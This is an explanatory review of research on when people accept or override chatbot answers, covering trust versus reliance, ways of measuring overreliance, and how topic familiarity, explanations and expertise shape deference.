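# When people accept chatbot answers and when they override them: topic familiarity, recency and source credibility

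## What it means to accept or override a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When people ask a chatbot a factual question, they have to decide whether to accept the answer as it stands. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people make this decision and how often it turns out well. The decision may depend on, among other things, how much the person already knows about the topic, how recent the matter is, and how credible the source of the answer seems.

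*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and that six in ten read AI summaries, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. Searching for information is among the most common uses of chatbots, and 42% of all adults used one for this, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

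Suppose a user asks a chatbot when applications to a public agency close, and it replies that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses this case to distinguish three responses. The user can accept the answer, deferring to the chatbot, and plan for Friday. She can check it by asking where the notice says so or by opening the agency's own page. Or she can override it and plan for Monday because she remembers the notice giving that day. Checking only postpones the choice, since she must still settle on a date afterwards. In the recorded conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they could have checked, though a user who checks in another tab without mentioning it may look the same in the transcript as one who accepted the answer.

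### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. It is how strongly a person believes a source will serve them well when they cannot be certain, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 UK adults to rate their trust in chatbots' information on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% for advice on personal relationships.

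Figures like these don't show what any of the respondents would do about the Friday deadline. That is a question of reliance, meaning whether a person adopts a particular answer when making a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having weighed its advice. Someone else may think little of a system but rely on it because they have no alternative.

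People can distrust a chatbot's answer and still accept it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers questioned a language model about scientific papers and then edited a text that the model had written. Each researcher did this once with ordinary source citations and once with an interface that split the model's answers into separate claims and marked those without support in the papers. The more detailed interface lowered the researchers' trust but made no significant difference to how much of the text they changed. The result suggests that distrust doesn't always lead to action. It is weaker evidence that distrust never does, because a sample of 26 could easily miss a modest effect and the participants were short of time.

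*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case. Students answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and answered those five again, learning the correct answer each time. For one group, the experimenters had instructed the chatbot to argue for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, 61% of these students still switched to the chatbot's answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7. The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest, because each student had felt very unsure about the fifth question and so had little reason to keep their first answer, and because Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

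People's trust ratings are clearly related to whether they accept a chatbot's answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants to rate their trust in a simulated AI assistant after each of 30 problems, then looked at what they did on the next one. Doctors who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the assistant still accepted it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are based on averages for each level of trust, which hide much of the variation in individual choices.

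The most likely reason for the difference is that the questions were about different things. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated one assistant, on one kind of problem, moments before their next decision. Respondents to a national survey answer questions about chatbots in general and a broad topic, with no decision to make, so there is much less reason to expect their answers to predict what they do in a particular case.

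### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot can arrive at "Friday" in two ways. The first is from its training data, the text from which the model learned. Training leaves the model with statistical patterns that carry many facts, but no stored copy of the documents to look up. The data also contain little or nothing from after the knowledge cutoff. If the agency published its notice after the cutoff, the model has not learned the date, though it may still produce a plausible one.

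The second route is web retrieval. The system searches the web and gives the model text from the pages it finds, along with the user's question. The model then writes a reply from that material. Retrieval can bring in a notice published this morning, but a chatbot with web access may fail to search when it should.

A date that the model produces from training patterns looks much the same to the user as one it takes from the agency's page, because the same model writes the sentences. Both are equally fluent and definite, and either can come with the phrase "according to the official notice". Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers in their sample appealed in general terms to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may have lost some links that users saw, but the gap is very wide.

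*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) uses the term "source barrier" for the problem users face when a chatbot answers without retrieval. They have no source to open, so they can't easily verify the answer or judge how much to believe it. Links lower this barrier but don't remove it, because the model still gathers and summarises the information and may misrepresent a page it cites.

### How researchers measure reliance

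Most experiments use the judge-advisor design, a procedure borrowed from research on human advice. A person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide both before and after seeing the advice.

When the answer is a number, researchers compute the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the gap between the two. If someone first guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, hears 60,000, and settles on 45,000, the weight is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled over 100,000 such judgements from 49 studies and found that compromise was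 the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare. Results varied a great deal between studies, and in some of them people rejected the advice more often than they compromised.

Splitting the difference between Friday and Monday makes no sense for the deadline question, so for questions like this researchers count choices instead. The simplest count is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. But this includes answers the person would have given anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from cases where the person and the AI agreed at the outset. A switch rate avoids the problem by counting changes of mind. Srinivasan and Thomason, for instance, take only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and measure how often the person switched to the AI's answer.

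The judge-advisor design achieves this clarity by requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's. In ordinary life they often have no prior answer, since, as Jones and colleagues observe, people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know. Someone who has just defended a guess in writing may treat contrary advice differently from someone who came with an open question, and the design cannot show how much that matters.

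### A hundred questions

To tell whether a person chose well by agreeing with a chatbot or switching to its answer, a researcher has to know which answers were right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90 of the answers, of which 76 are right and 14 are wrong. Her overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Her underreliance, the share of right answers she rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

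That last figure measures her readiness to accept. Her discrimination, how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is a separate matter, and a rough measure of it is the gap between the share of right answers she accepts (95%) and the share of wrong ones (70%). Two invented companions show why the distinction is worth the trouble:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Underreliance | Overreliance | Gap |
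|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% | 25 points |
| One who accepts nine in ten at random | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0 points |
| A warier user | 40 | 5 | 45% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The random user accepts answers as readily as the first user but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The warier user overrelies far less, 25% against 70%, but the gap between how often they accept right answers and wrong ones has not widened. They accept fewer answers of both kinds and reject half of the right ones. So when an experimenter reports that a warning label or a new interface reduced overreliance, it makes sense to also check what happened to underreliance.

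The rates also depend on which cases are counted. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the first user, working alone, would have agreed with the chatbot on 50 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. She would then have scored 60 by herself. They disagree on 40 questions, and the chatbot is right on 30 of them. If she never abandons an answer on which they agreed, her totals mean that she switched on 26 of those 30 and on 4 of the 10 where she had been right. If only disagreements are counted, as Srinivasan and Thomason do, her overreliance drops from 70% to 40% and her underreliance rises from 5% to 13%, although her behaviour is the same. Ten of the 14 wrong answers she accepted were mistakes she would have made without the chatbot. Comparisons between studies can therefore be badly misleading, since Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using measures that cover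 all cases and ten using measures based on initial disagreement.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the separation of readiness from discrimination into a formal definition. Their reliance level is the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that the two first answers differed:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

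One way to measure reliance on AI is to compare people's choices with those of an ideally rational chooser who has the same information. The lost score can then be divided into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

The user in the example switched on 30 of 40 disagreements, so γ is 75%. If we generously assume that she had enough information to pick the right side every time, the ideal chooser would also switch on 75%, the 30 disagreements where the chatbot was right, and would finish with 90 correct answers to her 82. Her reliance loss is therefore zero, and the whole shortfall of eight questions is discrimination loss. In Guo and colleagues' sense she does not over-rely on the chatbot, even though she accepted 70% of its errors. Urging her to be more sceptical across the board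 would not help her tell which disagreements she is right about.

### What a good choice would be

Accepting every answer would have given her 80 correct answers, so her overrides gained her two. This suggests a benchmark for a single question, which is to defer when the chatbot is more likely than the user to answer it correctly. The chatbot's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine that. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time may be almost always right about the boiling point of ethanol but usually wrong about the opening hours of the user's local library, which she visits every week.

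The benchmark rates a choice by what the user could know when she made it, so its results can differ from the error rates. A user who knew only the overall odds would do best to side with the chatbot in all 40 disagreements, since it is right in 30 of them. She would then accept all 20 wrong answers and score 100% on overreliance, despite making the best available decision every time. Guo and colleagues similarly object that right-or-wrong scoring treats misjudging a toss-up the same as following the AI when it was very likely to be wrong. A high rate of accepted errors is concerning mainly when the user had, or could easily have got, some sign that the answer was wrong. Checking is worthwhile because it may reveal such a sign, and it is more worthwhile for an application deadline than for a pub quiz.

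In practice the user doesn't know how likely she or the chatbot is to be right, so she has to estimate both. She can judge her own chances by how familiar she is with the topic, though people sometimes overestimate what they know. If the subject is recent, the chatbot may be less reliable because changes may have come after its knowledge cutoff, but she will seldom know the cutoff date or whether the chatbot looked anything up. A named or linked source may make her trust the answer more, whether or not the source supports it.

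## Why people accept answers on unfamiliar topics

The user who overrode the chatbot's Friday deadline was able to because she remembered reading Monday in the notice. Someone with no date in mind has nothing to compare Friday with. They would probably reject an absurd answer, such as a date in the last century, but dates in the next few weeks will all look about equally plausible.

They could still check the agency's website, but that takes time, and a newcomer to a topic may not know what to search for or which sources are good. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people judged factual claims. Those who read Wikipedia passages spent an average of 2.53 minutes on each claim and judged 73% of the claims correctly. Those who read a ChatGPT explanation instead spent an average of 1.01 minutes and were about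 as accurate, at 74%.

A reader who has no opinion and doesn't want to check can still judge an answer by how fluent, detailed and confident it sounds. These are fairly good signs of knowledge in people, since most find it hard to talk smoothly and at length about something they don't understand. They are much less reliable in a language model, which produces fluent text about almost anything, including topics it gets wrong.

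### Length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its writing. Their 301 participants read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

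The discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence rating. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

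In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was long, short, or only that statement. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, which would be sensible if the wording reflected the model's real chances of being right. Their confidence also rose with length, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

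The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were noticeably better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, apparently because people who knew an answer was doubtful still didn't know a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They did tend to override the weaker answers, since the models were right on about half of the questions overall but only 39% of those where participants chose a different answer. Participants were right on 33% of those same questions.

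The accuracy figures are of historical interest only, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. How people respond to an answer's length and tone is less likely to have changed.

### When the explanation is wrong

Si and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers and gave each 20 claims to mark as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool each other, so they were hard to judge by common sense. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, gave the right verdict on 78% of them. The table separates the claims ChatGPT judged correctly from those it got wrong, including for the groups that never saw its verdicts.

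| What people saw | Correct judgements where ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, and worse than if they had tossed a coin. Two of the most common reasons people gave for their decisions were that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and that they knew nothing about the topic, so they just trusted ChatGPT.

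People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave facts that supported the claim. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about the judge, but can't catch a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

Accuracy on these claims rose from 35% to 43% when people saw the passages next to the explanation, but with only 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Current chatbots make fewer errors than GPT-3.5 did, so people see wrong explanations less often, but we can't infer from this how they respond to the ones they do see.

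### What knowing the topic changes

Si and colleagues did not measure how much each person knew about each claim. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this for mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basic science but would struggle with problems this hard. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement. The AI was DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long stretch of working before it answers, and the researchers picked the problems so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

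Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues assigned them at random to five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's full reasoning trace, meaning the working it produced beforehand
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display
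- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it.

Their main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from overreliance. The user in the hundred-question example had an overreliance rate of 70%, but her false trust was 16%, because 14 of the 90 answers she accepted were wrong. False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In their study the AI was wrong half the time, so a participant who accepted answers at random would have false trust of about 50%.

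| What people saw | Knew the solution: accuracy / false trust | Might solve it: accuracy / false trust | Could not solve it: accuracy / false trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
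| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

When people saw only the answer, false trust was 29.2% if they said they knew the solution and 54.3%, no better than chance, if they could not solve the problem. It was still 51.0% if they thought they might be able to solve it. False trust also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it were wrong on one question in ten, someone who accepted its answers at random would have false trust of 10%, so these results don't mean that half of what people accept on unfamiliar topics in everyday use is wrong.

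Some of the difference may come from the procedure. Only people who said they knew the solution had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, and having just committed to an answer could make anyone compare more carefully. The problems people recognised were probably also easier. The individual figures are uncertain because each group made at most 200 judgements, which the table splits three ways. Figures such as 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 out of 13, so a few people could have changed them considerably.

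Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest in the group that saw the answer alone, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. These overall results don't support the claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. They suggest in a footnote that people with limited knowledge couldn't judge an answer on its own, which is plausible, but the claim remains unsupported.

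Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, mainly right ones. People who saw the answer alone accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a gap of 6 points. The gap was 16 points with the one-sided explanation (74% and 58%) and 21 points with both the full trace (75% and 54%) and the two-sided explanation (68% and 47%). The two-sided group accepted the smallest share of wrong answers of the five groups. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers (66%) and fewer wrong ones (51%) than those who saw the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues state that only the two-sided explanation improved both figures. With 25 people in each group, a difference of 4 points in the share of wrong answers accepted comes to about four judgements, so it would be unwise to rank the explanations on this basis.

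### Arguments for both sides

A two-sided explanation gives an uninformed reader a competing view to compare with the answer, but it also removes the convenience of a clear verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing ChatGPT's ordinary explanation with arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the ordinary explanation was right.

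Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the chatbot is right. If p is the share of questions it gets right, two-sided explanations gain 21 points on a share 1 − p of the questions and lose 14 points on a share p. The gain and loss are equal when

21(1 − p) = 14p, which gives p = 0.6.

At those rates, two-sided explanations help only if the chatbot is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of Si and colleagues' claims, so the loss was larger than the gain. Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, where two-sided explanations would help by the same calculation. For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, arguing against every answer would lose about 13 points and gain about 1. The exact rates would surely differ with another model and other readers, but two-sided explanations are still likely to do more harm than good when the chatbot is highly accurate.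 This suggests saving counterarguments for questions on which the model's internal confidence is low.

A model can also write a persuasive case for the wrong side. One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly put him fifth when arguing against the claim but third when arguing for it, and appealed to Wikipedia both times. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could see that the two arguments conflicted but not which was right.

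### A study in which familiarity made no difference

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no sign that familiarity affects acceptance. They asked 208 people to review eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. Everyone could click to read the two documents the model had based its verdict on. At the end, participants said how much they had already known about each claim before the study.

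People reported using their own knowledge more when they already knew something about a claim, but they agreed with the AI about as often as they did on claims that were new to them. Across the three groups, agreement ranged from 51% to 55% for claims they knew something about and from 53% to 59% for new ones.

The task may account for this. Participants chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" rather than between "true" and "false", so a person who knew that the AI was wrong and a person who merely felt unsure would both pick research. The instructions also asked participants to treat every claim as new and to try to disregard what they already knew. They had little knowledge to disregard, because Warren and colleagues had removed claims that early testers found too familiar. Participants reported full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time.

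Knowledge of a topic could also affect which verdicts people accept without changing their overall rate of agreement. The AI was right on half of the claims, so if familiarity led people to accept more of its right verdicts and reject just as many more of its wrong ones, the two changes would cancel out.

Ignorance may also have mattered less because checking was so easy. The documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. Overall, participants used 73% of the AI's right predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. That gap is much wider than in any of Palod and colleagues' groups, who had no way to look anything up. The materials were too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that people rely on how an answer looks mainly when evidence is hard to get.

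### Ignorance as a reason to check

Some people become more careful when they know little. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello (2023) watched ten university students research osmosis, stock-market metrics and income disparity using a GPT-3.5 chat window next to an ordinary search engine. One student found the chat easier for topics she knew nothing about, since it saved her from going through pages of unfamiliar information. Another knew nothing about the stock-market topic and so said, "I should probably check what the AI is telling me". On the other two topics, the chat had seemed to agree with what that student already knew. A third found it easier to trust the chat when it confirmed something they had already worked out.

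These reactions are compatible because a quick overview is most useful on an unfamiliar topic, where its mistakes are also hardest to notice. The student who wanted to check the stock-market answers also said that the chat had helped most on the topic they knew least about. Whether people check the answers may depend on how much time they have. One student who was running out of time began copying the chat's replies straight into their notes.

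Capra and Arguello also worried that a little knowledge could make people too trusting. If a chatbot lists three causes of income disparity and the reader recognises two of them, the reader may take this as a sign that the third is right too, although the model could have made it up. The researchers did not test this, and their study was preliminary, with a single researcher analysing it in a few days. All ten participants were students at a large university, who were probably more used to questioning sources than most people.

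### Giving up on "I don't know"

Instead of accepting or overriding an answer, people can leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose this model knowing that it almost always got these questions wrong.

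In the first experiment, people without the AI left 36% of the questions unanswered, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. People who saw no advice left 35% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for those who saw it.

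The answers they gave instead were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

The difference in correct answers means that the AI must have led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling blanks. Those people may have been guessing. The scoring accepted "green" for the turtle and "a car" for a question about which vehicle a character drives, so a sensible guess could earn a point. Someone who replaced that guess with a specific but false detail from the AI lost the point.

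Deferring to the AI could have been sensible even though its advice was usually wrong, because participants didn't know that it was. A person who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle is might reasonably expect an AI to do better. Marcoccia and colleagues are therefore too quick to conclude from the bad advice that people's deference can't have been a sensible use of a reliable tool. Some of the experiments also offered 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, with nothing for declining, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above one half. People who could consult the AI under these rules rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so they were right to answer by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high.

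Money made people somewhat more careful. In the second and third sets of results with payments, where every question came with a reminder, people with AI advice declined to answer 7% or 8% of the time, up from 1% or 2%. They also gave more right answers. In the experiments where they could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often. So some people seem to have had doubts but acted on them only when a wrong answer cost them something.

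### Whether it is a mistake to defer

If people should defer to a chatbot whenever it is more likely than they are to be right, then knowing little about a topic is a reason to accept its answer, because the chatbot only has to do better than a guess. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lost accuracy on the questions where they overrode the model. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations and then made up their own minds scored 74%, but they would have scored 78% by accepting all of its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

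This reasoning compares the chatbot's answer only with the user's own guess, but the user could also check the answer or leave the question open. The reasoning also assumes that the chatbot is reliable on the topic, which is harder to judge when the topic is unfamiliar.

A topic can be unfamiliar to the user but thoroughly covered in a model's training data, like osmosis, which many textbooks and websites explain. Other facts may rarely have been written down anywhere, such as which car a minor character in an Italian comedy drives. A model has had little to learn from in that case, but it can still name a plausible car. The two answers look the same to someone who knows nothing about either subject.

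In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five right. Claude got three, or four if one accepts its reply that the animal on a pirate ship's bow varies between Asterix albums. All three correctly described a character's braided hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, a well-known film that fans have written about in detail, but none identified the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 named a scooter, Gemini replied that she has no car of her own, and Claude named a different Toyota.

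The researchers picked these six questions because they expected models to get them wrong, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for rare facts in general. These systems correctly answered most of the questions that Step 3.5 Flash got wrong, which shows that models can answer some questions about obscure details. The results are also consistent with models making more errors on topics that less has been written about, although visual details may be difficult for other reasons.

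Web retrieval can help when a page with the fact exists and the system finds it. In Si and colleagues' older experiment, giving ChatGPT Wikipedia passages raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 59.5% to 78%. It was right on 80% of claims when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and on 68% when they did not. But retrieval can also make a wrong answer about a rare fact look better supported. Claude attributed its Toyota answer to the Internet Movie Car Database, the kind of source that someone who had never seen the film would expect to be right.

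## Why people override answers on topics they know

Anyone who remembered Monica's small blue Toyota from *Like a Cat on a Highway* could have rejected all three chatbots' answers immediately, whatever source they cited. But a viewer who misremembered the car as a Fiat would have rejected the right answer just as quickly.

People who know a topic can notice errors that a newcomer would miss. They are also more confident in their own answers, so they discount any answer that differs, right or wrong. Noticing errors helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, but discounting makes them less likely to accept either, which reduces overreliance and increases underreliance. An observer who sees a single override usually can't tell whether the person noticed an error or trusted their own answer more.

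### Noticing an error

A rough idea of the truth is sometimes enough for people to override a chatbot's answer. In *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 25 people in Singapore debated local issues in a simulated online forum, each with a chatbot to consult. One participant asked for the country's gross domestic product, got US$36.3 billion, and could see that this was wrong by a factor of ten.

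Other errors take a specialist to catch. In *SpheriCity* (2026), experts tried out a chatbot for sustainability decisions. One noticed that it used a report on Athens in answers about a programme that Athens does not belong to, a fact few outsiders would know. The experts took such errors as signs that the chatbot might be misrepresenting the reports in other ways too.

Palod and colleagues' participants were also much less likely to accept wrong answers to problems they already knew how to solve. But participants in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) missed some errors in chatbot answers even though they had background knowledge and knew the purpose of the experiment.

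### Egocentric discounting

People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw another student's estimate for each date and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, meaning that students moved about 27% of the way toward the other estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, a student first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees an estimate of 1830. At the average weight, the student would revise the guess to 1885. Splitting the difference would have given 1867 or 1868, close to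 the actual date of 1869.

Yaniv also split the students into halves by the accuracy of their first estimates. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. Some difference makes sense, because people who know more have less to gain from advice. But 0.20 was too low, because the more accurate students' first estimates were only about as good as the advice. Their estimates were off by 46 years on average and the advisers' by about 50.

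In a later experiment, Yaniv generated the advice by adding years to each student's first estimate or subtracting them, so that half of it pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Averaged over small, medium and large changes, the weights were:

| Students | Helpful advice | Unhelpful advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better informed | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Less informed | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

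The better-informed students gave less weight to both good and bad advice. They were also slightly better at telling the two apart, but that difference between the groups was not statistically reliable.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and that those who know more discount it more because they can recall more reasons. Unlike Yaniv's advisers, chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, so people may discount those answers less.

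Discounting the advice added little to the students' errors. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight they gave it in the first experiment would have reduced their errors by only 3% to 6%, since even a small move towards the advice brings most of the benefit. But someone who discounts advice about the Friday deadline can't move partway towards it, so they will keep their own answer.

### Experts and algorithms

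Logg et al. (2019) tested whether experts discount advice from algorithms as well as advice from people. They recruited 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made one forecast each about Tesla's sales, sanctions for cyberattacks and Brexit. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm.

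Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave it little weight either way. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the public's were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, because the professionals used it so little.

This suggests that expertise leads people to discount algorithms, but the accuracy result depends on only three forecasts. For one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. Logg et al. also combined all four tasks in the analysis, although they expected the professionals to feel no more expert than the public about the man's weight or Tesla's sales. The groups differed in other ways too, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

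People who claim no expertise also favour their own judgement. In another of Logg et al.'s experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own, even though they had not yet made an estimate or seen the information they would base it on.

More recent work points to a different reason why experts rely too little on AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. Those who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of the advice as the session went on. They had no cause to do so, because the advice was always appropriate and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

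Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on decisions the researchers picked at random. These participants knew it would advise selectively, and the self-rated experts among them accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. The researchers also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's input because they found it so taxing to evaluate. Experts may therefore ignore good advice partly because they are tired of assessing it.

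### Tutors who were no more accurate than the public

Tutors rejected correct AI suggestions more often than members of the public did in an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public first completed a short training module on effective praise, meaning roughly praise that is sincere, specific and about effort rather than talent. They then read comments that tutors had written to praise a student and judged whether each was effective.

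Each participant judged 20 comments with each of five displays. One had no AI, and the other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words in the comment highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the comments so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20. The first row of the table gives people's error rates on the same two kinds of comment when they couldn't see the verdict.

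| Display | Errors where AI was right: tutors | Errors where AI was right: public | Errors where AI was wrong: tutors | Errors where AI was wrong: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25.1% | 22.3% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict alone | 20.6% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 15.6% | 11.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
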